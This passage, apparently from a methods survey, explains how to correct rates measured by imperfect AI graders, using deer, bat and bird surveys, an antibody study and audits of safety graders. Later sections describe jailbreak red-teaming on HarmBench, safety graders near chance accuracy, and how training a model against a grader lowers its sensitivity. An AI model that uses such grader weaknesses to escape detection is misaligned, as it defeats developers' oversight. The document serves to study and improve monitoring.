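Fiedler tested what happens when a grader's error rates differ between two models. He was estimating each model's accuracy, so the grader accepted or rejected answers instead of flagging unsafe ones. In the simulations, the models' true accuracies differed by five percentage points. Fiedler first varied the grader's J while keeping its values on the two models 0.05 apart. He then fixed J at 0.3 on the first model and widened the gap from 0 to 0.3.

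When both models shared one set of error rates, intervals from the Rogan-Gladen correction contained the true difference too rarely, even at moderate values of J. At a gap of 0.3, the corrected comparison had more bias and lower coverage than the uncorrected one. PPI++ used labelled answers from each model, and its coverage stayed close to 95% throughout.

Fiedler then repeated the comparison with real graders on MMLU-Pro, whose answer key gives the true labels. The graded models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct option. A random third of the questions served as the audit and the rest as the test set. The table shows the biology results with Mistral Large as the grader.

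| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| Youden's J | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Raw acceptance rate | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |
| Rogan-Gladen, own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% |
| PPI++ | 80.7% | 65.8% |

The grader rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers but almost none of Qwen's. As a result, the raw comparison put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen when it was really 4.8 points ahead.

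Correcting both models with Qwen's error rates made the mistake larger. If p_A and p_B are the raw rates, and both corrections use the same f and J, then f cancels:

(p_A − f)/J − (p_B − f)/J = (p_A − p_B)/J.

As long as J is positive, a shared correction magnifies the raw difference without changing its sign. Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 points by 0.38 gives about −33 points, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, the corrected difference was −22 points. A reader who saw only these intervals would have been confident that the worse model was better.

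Using each model's own error rates removed the false confidence but left little information about the difference. The grader's J on Gemma was so low that the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

PPI++ performed better for two reasons. It measures the gap between the grader's labels and the true ones separately for each model, so the gaps need not be equal. It also gives the grader little weight when J is low. On Gemma's answers, the variance-minimising λ was only about 0.08, so the estimate was close to the accuracy in the audit. This did not require more labels, because Fiedler split the same total number between the two models.

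PPI++ still overestimated Gemma's true lead of 4.8 points, putting it at 14.9 points with one grader and 13.7 with the other. Doubling the labels changed these estimates little, and three of the four intervals lay entirely above the true lead. All four estimates depended on the same third of the questions, so an unlucky split could have affected them all. Even correcting Qwen's accuracy with Qwen's own error rates gave 57.7%, far below the true 71.8%, which also suggests that the audit questions were unusual.

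The mathematics questions show that checking for a difference in J is not enough to justify sharing error rates. The two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. For both graders, the 95% interval for the difference in J included zero, so a developer might have decided to share error rates. But the shared correction estimated that Gemma was 8.9 points behind with one grader and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. The PPI++ estimates were within about a point of the true difference.

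Raw comparisons can also be right by luck. When grading law questions, Mistral Large had a J of only 0.14 on one model and 0.18 on the other, and it greatly overstated both models' accuracy. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the raw difference between the models was 2.5 points and the true difference was 2.6.

These tests covered only two fairly small models and four subjects. The graders also applied a slightly different standard from the answer key. They judged whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the key lists only the correct option. A lucky guess therefore counts as correct even if the grader rightly rejects the reasoning. This mismatch may explain part of the low J. A safety evaluation has the same problem if its grader and its human reviewers apply different definitions of "unsafe".

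### Can repeated judgments replace human labels?

If a grader judges the same output several times, the pattern of its verdicts contains some information about its reliability. A latent-class model is meant to estimate the true rate and the grader's error rates from these repeats, without human labels. It assumes that each output belongs to one of two hidden classes, here right and wrong answers, and that the grader accepts outputs in one class more often.

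Suppose the grader judges each item N times and accepts it k times. If the repeats are independent within each class, then

P(k) = θ × Binomial(k; N, s) + (1 − θ) × Binomial(k; N, f),

where Binomial(k; N, s) is the probability of k acceptances in N independent tries that each succeed with probability s. With at least three repeats per item, the distribution of k determines θ, s and f, provided that J is positive. Without that condition, the data fit equally well if the two classes trade places.

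Zhang and Martinez tested this model in their study of repeated judgments described earlier. Their seven graders, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judged 250 answers under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments. The answers came from two benchmarks, one balanced between right and wrong answers and a harder one where 24% of the sampled answers were right. Together, the graders, prompts and benchmarks made 42 combinations. Zhang and Martinez used human labels only to check the results.

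Because a grader's repeated verdicts are strongly correlated, the counts cluster at zero and ten. Independent repeats would produce this pattern only if the grader almost never made mistakes, so the model estimates error rates close to zero. In all 42 settings, it underestimated the sum of the two error rates, by a median of 31 percentage points. This explains why its intervals for the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts) never contained the human-labelled value.

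Within a class whose average acceptance rate is μ, the beta-binomial version draws each item's acceptance probability from

Beta(μt, (1 − μ)t), where t = (1 − ρ)/ρ.

As before, ρ is the correlation between repeated judgments of an item. At ρ = 0, all items in a class have the same acceptance probability, and the model reduces to the binomial one. As ρ approaches 1, each item is either almost always accepted or almost always rejected. If a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers, ρ is 0.8, and each answer is judged ten times, the grader will accept about 12% of wrong answers all ten times. If the repeated judgments were independent, it would accept one wrong answer in ten million all ten times.

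Estimating ρ requires more repeats. With four judgments per item, k can take five values, whose probabilities must add up to one. This leaves four independent proportions for the four unknowns (θ, s, f and ρ), which might seem to be enough. But the equations are not linear, and Zhang and Martinez found cases with two solutions:

| | True rate | False-positive rate | Miss rate | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
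| Solution A | 50% | 15% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Solution B | 25% | 38% | 5% | 0.71 |

Both solutions give the same distribution of counts, so labelling more items four times each cannot show which is right. Zhang and Martinez prove that five judgments per item determine all four unknowns for almost every set of values. No number of repeats is enough when ρ is exactly 1, because every repeat is identical to the first judgment and adds no information.

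A model can have a unique solution in unlimited data and still give a poor estimate from 250 items. On the balanced benchmark, the beta-binomial model's intervals covered the true false-positive rate 90% of the time, but they were 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with 4 points for the binomial model. The wider intervals contained the true rate far more often, but they were often too wide to reveal much about the grader.

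On the harder benchmark, coverage of the false-positive rate was only 57%. J was zero or negative in seven of its 21 settings. All seven used the prompt that withheld the reference answer, which made the graders accept wrong answers at least as often as right ones. The model assumes J is positive, so it cannot describe these graders. Across both benchmarks, the error in the estimated true rate depended heavily on J.

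| Youden's J | Settings | Average error in true rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 33.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 4.6 |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 2.7 |

Even with a high J, estimates may be inaccurate when repeated judgments are strongly correlated. Zhang and Martinez simulated data from the beta-binomial model itself, with a true rate of 30% and a J of 0.75. With ten judgments per item and ρ = 0.5, the estimated true rate was off by 1.6 points on average, but the intervals contained the true rate 75% of the time. At ρ = 0.9, the average error was 8.2 points, the same as for a single uncorrected judgment, and coverage fell to 44%. Doubling the number of judgments barely improved the estimates of the grader's error rates.

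The bias at high correlation is a serious weakness because real graders had correlations in that range. On the balanced benchmark with its standard prompt, six of the seven graders had a ρ above 0.7. The simulation's coverage figures are not directly comparable with the benchmark study's, because the simulated intervals came from a simpler calculation than the study's Bayesian ones.

### When human labels helped

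Zhang and Martinez also simulated what happens when people label a random 50 of 500 items, again with a true rate of 30%, ten judgments per item and ρ = 0.5. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated true rate in percentage points.

| Method | J = 0.75 | J = 0.20 | J = −0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated judgments only | 8.3 | 31.8 | 37.5 |
| Human labels only | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
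| PPI | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| Beta-binomial model with human labels | 3.7 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

With a good grader, combining its labels with the 50 human labels cut the error nearly in half compared with using the human labels alone, about the same gain as tripling the number of human labels. When the grader was poor, the human labels alone did almost as well as the combination. The human labels also removed the need to assume that J is positive, because they show which class the grader accepts more often.

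The comparison favours the beta-binomial model because that model generated the data. The PPI row shows plain PPI. In the last two columns, PPI++ should give results close to those from the human labels alone.

In the benchmark data, labelling 10% of the items reduced the average error in the estimate of the true rate from 12.2 to 2.7 points when J was positive. This overstates the benefit of a random audit, because Zhang and Martinez chose labelled items whose mix of right and wrong answers was close to that of the whole sample, and so used much of the information the audit was meant to estimate. They acknowledge this and say they did it because a random sample of five items from the harder benchmark would often contain no right answers.

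The human labels improved the estimated rate but did not help the model classify individual unlabelled items. If a grader accepts right and wrong answers about equally often, labels on other items cannot show whether a particular answer is right. A developer who wants to find the unsafe transcripts, as well as estimate their rate, needs a better grader.

The lowest true rate in these tests was 24%, so none of them involved a rare behaviour. At a rate of 1%, a set of 250 items would contain only two or three positives.

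### Restricting the grader's error rates

Shen and colleagues' method, constrained maximum likelihood, confines the grader's error rates to 75% credible intervals from the audit. They tested it on two datasets in which people had labelled every item. In the Jigsaw Toxic Comment data, a small language model classified comments, and the rate to be estimated was how often it was wrong. A larger model was the grader and flagged the classifications it disagreed with. In SafeRLHF, people had labelled answers from the chatbot Alpaca-7B as safe or unsafe, and Llama 3.3 70B was the grader. Shen and colleagues drew small audits from each dataset 1,000 times and compared the estimates with the rate in the full data.

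The constraints lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A stratified version divided the outputs into three groups by the grader's confidence and assigned more human labels to the uncertain groups. It lowered the error by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and 30% on SafeRLHF, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. If mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction to having about 43% more.

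These gains come with some bias. The interval for each error rate should miss the true value in about a quarter of audits, and when it does, it shifts the estimate in the wrong direction. Shen and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which the developer fixes both error rates at single values. If those values are slightly wrong and grader labels are plentiful, the bias is about the same as when a developer reuses error rates from another population. The false-positive rate therefore again matters most for a rare behaviour.

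In the running example, with 1,000 audited transcripts and 99,000 others, fixing both error rates at their true values would cut the standard error from 0.25 to 0.05 percentage points. But if the assumed false-positive rate is wrong by more than about 0.21 points, the bias outweighs this gain. The assumed sensitivity would have to be wrong by more than about 21 points for the bias to outweigh it.

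Collecting more labels eventually makes a fixed constraint harmful, because it reduces the variance but not the bias. If the assumed false-positive rate is wrong by 0.1 points, the unconstrained method becomes more accurate once the audit exceeds about 4,400 transcripts, provided the number of grader labels grows in proportion. Intervals estimated from the audit are safer because they adapt as the audit grows.

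Shen and colleagues also ran simulations at low true rates, with a grader that had 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. At a true rate of 2%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 grader labels, the constrained method had a mean squared error of 0.00014, compared with about 0.00020 expected from human labels alone. At a true rate of 1%, the constrained method's error rose to 0.0060, about 60 times the 0.0001 expected from human labels alone.

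When the true rate was 1%, the average estimate was 1.8%, so the large error must come from a few runs with extremely high estimates. The fitting algorithm probably failed in these runs, because a rate near 100% cannot be the best fit to an audit in which almost every output is safe. A developer using this method for rare behaviour should compare its result with the simple human rate.

### False findings and badly chosen audits

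Evaluators often want to claim that two systems differ, not just report a rate for each. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* studies such claims in simulations and introduces evalstats, a Python package for making them. Significance tests on raw grader scores produced too many false findings. With numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when the grader's agreement with people was "almost perfect" according to several agreement measures.

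A likely reason is that a good grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias can be statistically significant. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 1%, but the grader's false-positive rate is 1.0% on one and 1.2% on the other. With 100,000 transcripts from each, the raw rates are 1.84% and 2.04%. This difference is 3.2 standard errors, giving a p-value of about 0.001, although the grader agrees with the true labels on nearly 99% of transcripts. If the false-positive rates were 20.0% and 20.2%, the same difference would be 1.1 standard errors, which is not statistically significant.

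The package applies PPI to nine common significance tests. To handle small audits, it stabilises the tuning parameter λ by pulling it towards a value estimated from the labelled data, and it includes the uncertainty in λ in the result. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises using a grader when ρ², its squared correlation with human labels, is at least 0.4, and not using it when ρ² is below 0.2. The running example's grader has a ρ² of 0.39, just below the threshold for being worth using.

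The package also requires at least 15 human labels before it reports results. This minimum suits evaluations in which both outcomes are common, but if only 1% of transcripts are unsafe, a random sample of 15 has an 86% chance of containing no unsafe ones. When that happens, ordinary PPI++ sets λ to zero and estimates a rate of exactly zero, however many transcripts the grader flagged.

No formula can repair an audit that leaves out part of the population. Suppose reviewers in the running example avoid long transcripts, which make up 20% of the total but contain half of the unsafe ones. The grader's false-positive rate is 1% on both kinds, but it catches 95% of the unsafe short transcripts and 75% of the unsafe long ones. A very large audit of short transcripts would lead to these estimates:

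| Method | Estimated rate (true rate 1%) |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.63% |
| PPI++ | 0.72% |
| PPI | 0.88% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.89% |

PPI++ does worse than the other two corrections here because it relies more on the rate from the human labels, which is too low among short transcripts. More labels of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

### Which errors the methods corrected

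| Source of error | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that do not depend on habitat | The deer model, with or without human scores | Thresholds and raw averages |
| Error rates that differ between two models | PPI++ with labels from each model, though it was inaccurate when J was very low | Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates |
| Correlated repeats | The beta-binomial model at moderate correlation, or with human labels | The binomial model; both models at high correlation without human labels |
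| A grader with zero or negative J | Methods that use human labels | Repeated judgments alone |
| Too few human labels | Constraints on the grader's error rates, when both outcomes were common | The same constraints at a 1% true rate |

Human error received the least attention. Cohen and colleagues simulated annotators whose mistakes were independent of the AI grader's. Fiedler used an answer key. Zhang and Martinez treated human labels as the truth, as did Shen and colleagues. None of the tests therefore shows what happens when people and the grader tend to misjudge the same outputs.

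The tests also provided little evidence about rare behaviour. The only results near a 1% true rate came from the credit card fraud data described earlier, where guided sampling produced intervals that were too narrow, and from Shen and colleagues' simulations with an artificial grader. No test combined a rare behaviour, a small random audit and a real grader whose false-positive rate differed between models.

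## Results from wildlife and disease surveys

In field surveys, the AI system or medical test makes real mistakes, but researchers rarely know the true answer, so they rely on weaker checks. These include whether a result fits established biology, matches a separate human survey, or holds up when they examine a smaller dataset more closely.

### Deer condition and habitat

In Cohen and colleagues' deer study, people scored 92 photographs and the AI scored all 104,464. The researchers compared their fusion model with the linear regression from their simulation, using the 90% confidence threshold. In both analyses, bucks in the autumn rut were in better condition than other deer, as biologists expect, because bucks put on weight before they compete for does. Only the fusion model linked good condition to green, open habitat, where deer can easily reach the vegetation.

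The regression discarded 30% of the sequences, treated a five-point score as a continuous measurement, and ignored the AI's errors, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences explains this finding. The habitat effect is plausible, and Cohen and colleagues predicted it, but nobody weighed or examined the deer to confirm it. An AI that scored deer too high in bright fields would have produced the same result.

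The closest outside evidence, an earlier study of deer killed by hunters, also found that females were in worse condition than males. However, it found worse condition where deer were abundant, while the camera study found better condition there. The two studies sampled deer differently, so neither result refutes the other.

Cohen and colleagues say their model needs a high proportion of human scores, although the AI's confidences did well alone in their simulation. A real AI, unlike the simulated one, may tend to give the wrong score to some kinds of deer, and only human scores can reveal this. With 92 scores across five categories, the field analysis depended almost entirely on the AI's confidences and on a prior that assumed the AI tends to be right.

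The researchers could have fitted the model without the 92 human scores and then used it to predict them. If the predictions had matched 70% of the scores, the standard error would have been about five percentage points. That is precise enough to detect whether the AI was very poor, but not to compare its errors in fields and forests.

### Random and targeted checks of howler monkey recordings

Katsis and colleagues compared several occupancy models using dawn recordings from 58 sites in Belize. The recorders were there to detect gunshots, but howler monkeys often set them off. A classifier scored each four-second clip, and the models estimated the share of sites where the recordings contained at least one howl. The researchers listened to more than 4,000 clips, some chosen at random and others for their high scores, and confirmed howls at 32 sites (55%). They treated 55% as the true share,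 although it could be higher because unchecked clips may also contain howls.

The table compares two ways of choosing ten clips per site for people to check. One takes a random clip every third day, and the other takes the clip with the highest score on each of those days.

| | Random clips | Highest-scoring clips |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with a confirmed howl | 9% | 36% |
| Standard occupancy model | 26% | 57% |
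| Continuous-score model | 61% | 53% |
| Multi-state model, very low threshold | 16% | 97% |

The standard occupancy model uses only the checked clips. It assumes that people never report a howl by mistake and uses the repeated checks at each site to estimate how often monkeys go undetected. Targeted checks suit this model because one confirmed howl proves that a site is occupied, no matter how the clip was chosen. Random checks found howls at only five sites, too few for a good estimate.

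The multi-state model also includes unchecked detections, and it uses the checks to estimate how reliable they are. It classifies each day at each site as having no detection, an uncertain detection or a confirmed one. The highest-scoring clips are much more likely than typical clips to contain a howl, so checking only those can make the uncertain detections look too reliable. This probably explains the estimate of 97%. Random checks also performed poorly with this model, partly because the comparison counted almost every clip as a detection. With a stricter threshold and targeted checks, the model's estimate was 68%.

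The same mistake could inflate an estimate of unsafe behaviour. Suppose the developer in the running example reads the 190 flagged transcripts with the highest scores and finds that 180 are unsafe. Applying that share to all 1,840 flags gives a rate of 1.74% from flagged transcripts alone, when the correct figure is 0.85%. The 180 cases prove that the behaviour occurs, but the developer needs a random sample of the flagged transcripts to estimate how many are unsafe.

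The comparison is somewhat biased towards targeted checks, because the highest-scoring clips were among those used to establish the 55%. Targeted checks also benefited from a good classifier and from howls being easy to recognise. Katsis and colleagues warn that they could take much more work with a weaker classifier or a species that is harder to detect.

The researchers also varied the score above which a clip counts as a detection. If a model describes false positives correctly, its estimate should stay about the same at any threshold. The simplest false-positive model's estimate was within 14 percentage points of the assumed truth at thresholds above 0.25, but up to 45 points off at lower ones. A developer can run a similar test by changing the grader's threshold, re-estimating its error rates from the same audit and checking whether the corrected rate changes by more than sampling error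 would explain.

### A model without human labels

Without any human checks, the continuous-score model estimated that howler monkeys were present at 72% of the sites. Ogawa, Gosselin and colleagues (2025), in *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data*, tested a related model that also uses no human labels. Its input is the highest score that BirdNET, an AI system that identifies birds by sound, gives in each hour of recording. Like the continuous-score model, it uses one normal distribution for the scores of true detections and another for false ones.

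In simulations, the new model's 95% intervals contained the true occupancy probability 84% to 94% of the time in three of four scenarios. In the fourth, which had few false positives, coverage was 45%. Coverage never exceeded 5% for three simpler models that each ignored missed calls, false positives or both. These figures exclude runs in which the fitting algorithm did not converge, which made up 10% to 30% of the new model's runs.

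Ogawa and colleagues then applied the models to five farmland birds at 49 recording sites in Germany. They simulated new data from each fitted model and checked whether the real data looked typical of it. The new model passed this test for all five species, while the simpler models nearly always failed. But when the researchers compared the predictions with separate surveys by ornithologists, the new model was no better at predicting where people had found the birds. (The surveys were an imperfect standard, because ornithologists can overlook birds that are present.)

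One reason may be that BirdNET confused tree sparrows with house sparrows, which sound similar, as its scores for the two species tended to rise together. The statistical model counts a high tree sparrow score as evidence of a tree sparrow, and this error can't be detected from the scores alone. A model of an AI grader could likewise reproduce the number of flags exactly while counting some harmless behaviour as unsafe.

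### Choosing which bat recordings to validate

Oram, Banner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging an observed-data likelihood improves the use of machine learning labels*, studied how to combine software's species labels for bat recordings with expert checks of some of them. Suppose a share πⱼ of recordings comes from species j, and the software labels that species as k with probability cⱼₖ. A recording that an expert identifies as species j and the software labels as k contributes πⱼcⱼₖ to the likelihood. If no expert has checked the recording, the true species could be any of them, so the contribution is the sum

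Σⱼ πⱼcⱼₖ.

A likelihood that uses this sum is called an observed-data likelihood. The binary model of AI grading described earlier already has this form, since its flag rate p adds up the flags from unsafe and safe outputs. A common alternative is data augmentation, which redraws provisional labels in each cycle, as the earlier Gibbs sampler does.

In simulations based on real data, Oram and colleagues found that the observed-data likelihood was faster and had smaller estimation errors when experts had checked few recordings. Both approaches describe the same posterior distribution, so the gain in accuracy probably comes from an algorithm that explores it better. Katsis and colleagues found that two Bayesian models failed to converge when they added human checks. They suspect the cause was code that sampled the hidden states instead of summing over them.

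Oram and colleagues also compared different probability sampling designs for choosing which labels to validate. If a design makes some recordings more likely to be chosen, the analysis has to allow for that. Suppose the developer in the running example audits 500 flagged and 500 unflagged transcripts. About 231 of the flagged transcripts and about one of the unflagged ones will be unsafe. Treating these 1,000 transcripts as a simple random sample would give a sensitivity of more than 99% and a false-positive rate of 35%, when the true values are 85% and 1%.

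The observed-data likelihood avoids this error if it includes the other 99,000 transcripts, because the grader's labels on them show how common flags are. This works as long as the choice of transcripts for human review depended only on the grader's label. If reviewers skip transcripts that look confusing, the model would also need to account for how that affected the choice.

### When birds are active

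Meliane, Rita and colleagues (2026), in *Nocturnal at Noon*, provide a better check, because experts had listened to every clip in their field test. The researchers wanted to know when three bird species in Florida are active. They started with clips that BirdNET had labelled as one of the species, and modelled the share of these detections that falls in hour b as

q × t(b) + (1 − q) × e(b),

where q is the share of detections that are real, t(b) is the share of real detections in that hour, and e(b) is the share of false ones. A simpler version assumes that false detections are equally common at all hours.

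To test the correction, Meliane and colleagues gave the model human labels for a random 20% of the clips, repeated this ten times, and compared the results with the pattern from all the human-confirmed clips. They measured the overlap between two patterns by taking the smaller of their shares in each hour and adding these up, so identical patterns have an overlap of 100%.

| | Cooper's hawk | Common nighthawk | Gray catbird |
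|---|---|---|---|
| Clips checked by experts | 395 | 807 | 899 |
| False detections | 34.7% | 17% | 19.5% |
| Overlap before correction | 79.7% | 93.2% | 97.4% |
| Overlap after correction | 90.0% | 95.7% | 96.8% |

The correction removed about half the error for the hawk but made the catbird estimate slightly worse. Meliane and colleagues explain the catbird result by noting that a random check can overestimate the error rate when false positives are rare. But false positives were not rare for the catbird, which had a higher share of them than the nighthawk.

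False detections reduce the overlap by their share of all detections multiplied by the mismatch between their timing and that of the real ones. This mismatch was about 13% (2.6/19.5) for the catbird and 59% for the hawk. The false catbird detections came at nearly the same hours as the real ones, so there was little bias to remove. A 20% sample also contains only about 35 false catbird clips, too few to estimate a 24-hour pattern reliably. The correction therefore probably added more random error than it removed in bias.

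The model corrects for false detections but not for missed calls. The "true" pattern is also based on clips that BirdNET picked out, so if BirdNET misses more calls at dawn, the corrected and true patterns will both understate activity then. Similarly, a developer who reads only flagged transcripts can learn when correct flags occur, but not when the grader misses unsafe behaviour.

### Specificity in the Santa Clara antibody survey

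Of these examples, the Santa Clara survey most resembles measuring a rare behaviour, because many of its 50 positives among 3,330 people could be false. The later version of the data that Gelman and Carpenter analysed included 13 studies of people known not to have antibodies. Gelman and Vehtari (2022) list the counts in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*. In seven of the studies, none of 2,412 people tested positive. In the other six, 16 of 912 did, or 1.8%, which is above the survey's raw rate of 1.5%.

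Pooling all 13 studies gives a false-positive rate of 16/3,324, or 0.48%. In the three sensitivity studies, the test detected 78 of 85, 27 of 37 and 25 of 35 known positives, a pooled sensitivity of 83%. With these values, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives an infection rate of 1.24%, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.7% to 1.8%. This would be fairly strong evidence that some people had been infected, but the calculation assumes that the test had the same error rates in every study.

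Gelman and Carpenter drop that assumption. They use the partial pooling model described earlier, in which the log-odds of the error rates follow normal distributions, here across antibody studies. The survey has its own error rates, f₁ and s₁, drawn from the same distributions as the others. The survey count then follows

50 ~ binomial(3,330, f₁ + (s₁ − f₁)θ),

where θ is the infection rate. Nobody validated the test on the survey's own participants, so the model has to predict f₁ and s₁ from the other studies. How uncertain those predictions are depends on σ_f and σ_s, which measure how much the error rates vary between studies.

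With a weak prior on this variation, the 95% interval for the infection rate was 0% to 16%. A tighter prior narrowed it to 0.1% to 2.1%. These intervals are for the people tested, whereas the survey's researchers weighted participants by sex, ethnicity and postcode to get their interval of 2.5% to 4.2%.

The upper limit of 16% looks implausibly high next to a raw rate of 1.5%. It would require the test to miss more than 90% of infections, which the weak prior allows. The tighter prior implies that sensitivity in a new study would typically be between about 78% and 87%. Gelman and Carpenter consider this range realistic, but the survey provides almost no evidence for it. When they varied the priors, the median infection rate hardly changed, but the upper limit depended strongly on how much sensitivity could vary.

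To check for this dependence, Gelman and Vehtari slightly strengthen or weaken one part of the model at a time and measure how far the posterior moves. In the version with weak priors, the infection rate was more than eight times as sensitive to the priors on the average error rates as to the survey count. The software flagged this as a sign that the prior might dominate the data. A developer could use the same check on a corrected rate of unsafe behaviour before trusting its interval.

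Gelman and Carpenter conclude that the data are compatible both with almost no infections and with the much higher rates the original researchers reported. They suggest retesting the positives or using a different kind of test on the same people. For an AI developer, the equivalent is the random check of flags described earlier.

Who takes part in a survey can also bias its results. The original researchers did not adjust for age, and dividing the county by sex, ethnicity, age and postcode would produce 1,856 groups for only 50 positive tests. Gelman and Carpenter propose a hierarchical model that estimates the rate in each group, then averages those rates, weighted by each group's share of the population. They could not apply it to the survey because the individual records were not public. A developer could use this approach to adjust an audit to the mix of prompts that users send, but it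 would not correct for differences that nobody measured.

### From wildlife to changing AI systems

Like measurements of rare unsafe behaviour, these surveys have few human labels, errors that depend on context and, in Santa Clara, a raw rate close to the false-positive rate. But AI models change faster than a howler monkey's call, which stays much the same from one survey to the next. A developer may replace a model every few months, and the new one may write differently, misbehave in new ways or discuss dangerous topics more often without doing anything wrong. The grader therefore has its own error rates on each release, as an antibody test does in each study.

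In the antibody studies, Gelman and Carpenter's tighter prior gives a typical false-positive rate of about 0.5% and a σ_f of about 0.7. Using these central estimates, the false-positive rate in a new study would lie between about 0.1% and 2.1% with 95% probability. If a grader's false-positive rate varied this much between releases, a raw rate of 1.84% on an unaudited release would be compatible with any true rate from zero to about 2%, even if the grader's sensitivity were known to be 85%. Whether graders vary this much would have to be measured.

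Developers may also train a new release to avoid the behaviour that the grader catches, a problem that has no equivalent in camera surveys of sick deer. For example, the earlier grader catches every blatant case and half of the subtle ones. If training removes all 700 blatant cases among the 1,000 unsafe transcripts, the true rate falls from 1% to 0.3%, and the grader's sensitivity falls from 85% to 50%. A developer who keeps using the old error rates will get a corrected rate of about 0.18%, which exaggerates the improvement.

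Developers have some advantages over ecologists, who cannot retake a poor photograph of an animal years later. Developers can generate new outputs from the exact model they want to measure, give several reviewers the complete text, and run old and new releases on the same prompts.

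## What human checks show about the errors of AI safety graders

In the antibody studies, a test's false-positive rate varied between groups of people. To find out whether AI graders' error rates vary as much, people have to relabel outputs that a grader has already judged. Most audits of safety graders have been small, and few sampled outputs at random from the population of interest. The audits still show that a grader can be accurate on one set of outputs and inaccurate on another.

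### An audit of outputs that a grader had flagged

The largest of these audits is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Mila and other institutions. It covers red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful content and report how often they succeed. The researchers tested four open-weight models on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, using five methods. One method sends the request unchanged. The other four search automatically for wordings that work, and differ in how many attempts they make and whether a grader's score guides the search.

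People scored 6,642 outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted a score of 3 or more as harmful. (One passage gives 6,442 labels, but the two batches, of 2,370 and 4,272, add up to 6,642.) They compared these labels with the verdicts of four safety graders, all published in 2024. The comparison used 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless for every combination of model and method, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The graders' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. On a balanced set, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so these figures imply a J of 0.14 or 0.06.

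Accuracy depended on the combination of grader, tested model and method. With unchanged requests, one grader was right on 45% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. If the 2,746 outputs divide evenly among the 20 combinations of model and method, this gap is about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence because the pair was picked out as an example. On average, the smaller models' outputs were slightly harder to judge than the larger models'.

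The researchers measured how often another grader, JailJudge, gives a random harmful output a higher score than a random harmless one. On Llama 3.1 8B, this ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the test method, where 50% is chance. Changing the score threshold for flagging an output cannot correct ranking this poor.

Accuracy also varied between categories of harm, and considerably between individual requests. Keeping only the 41 requests that the graders judged most accurately raised average accuracy to 70%. Part of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the gain. They offer the 41 requests as a more reliable benchmark, but a rate measured on requests that are easy to judge may not hold for the rest.

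Labelling errors cannot explain such low accuracy. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels. Even if 5% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect grader would still score about 90% on a balanced set. The definition of harm may matter more. An answer counted as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked, so a grader that looks for usable instructions would mark some of these answers harmless.

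### What the audit leaves out

People labelled only outputs that a fifth AI grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, because most attempts fail and reading the failures would have used up the labelling budget. The audit therefore cannot show how much harm StrongREJECT missed.

This selection also makes the other four graders look worse than they would on all outputs. Suppose two graders both have the running example's error rates on the developer's 100,000 transcripts. Suppose also that the second flags 90% of the 850 unsafe transcripts that the first caught, and half of the 990 safe ones that the first wrongly flagged. The second grader would then be right on 70% of a balanced sample of the first grader's flags, compared with 92% of a balanced sample of all transcripts.

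Accuracy near 50% in this audit therefore means that once StrongREJECT has flagged an output, the other graders add little information about whether the flag is right. They may still be useful for finding harmful outputs among everything a model writes.

The flags were mostly wrong. The paper describes 1,437 of the 6,642 labelled outputs as harmful and gives their share as 78%, but that count works out to 22%. The count must be correct, because the paper also reports that the number of outputs falls as the score rises from 1 to 5. Scores 1 and 2 must therefore account for at least two-fifths of the outputs, which rules out a harmless share of only 22%.

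The researchers corrected the reported success rates by multiplying them by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In the running example, this gives 1.84% × 46% = 0.85%, the share of transcripts that are both unsafe and flagged. The true rate is higher because it also includes the unsafe transcripts the grader missed.

The correction can still change which test method looks most effective. In one case, the method that made the most attempts had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Evaluators usually count a request as a success if the grader flags any output for it. With a false-positive rate of 1%, 100 independent harmless outputs have a 63% chance of producing at least one false flag. The method in this case made up to 10,000 attempts per request.

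### The direction of the error depends on the setting

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared two kinds of grader on 596 human-labelled outputs. A classifier trained for the task flagged too many outputs, while general chat models prompted to grade the same outputs missed many of the harmful ones, with sensitivities from 6% to 65%. Switching from the classifier to a chat model could therefore sharply lower the measured rate of harmful outputs without any change in the tested model.

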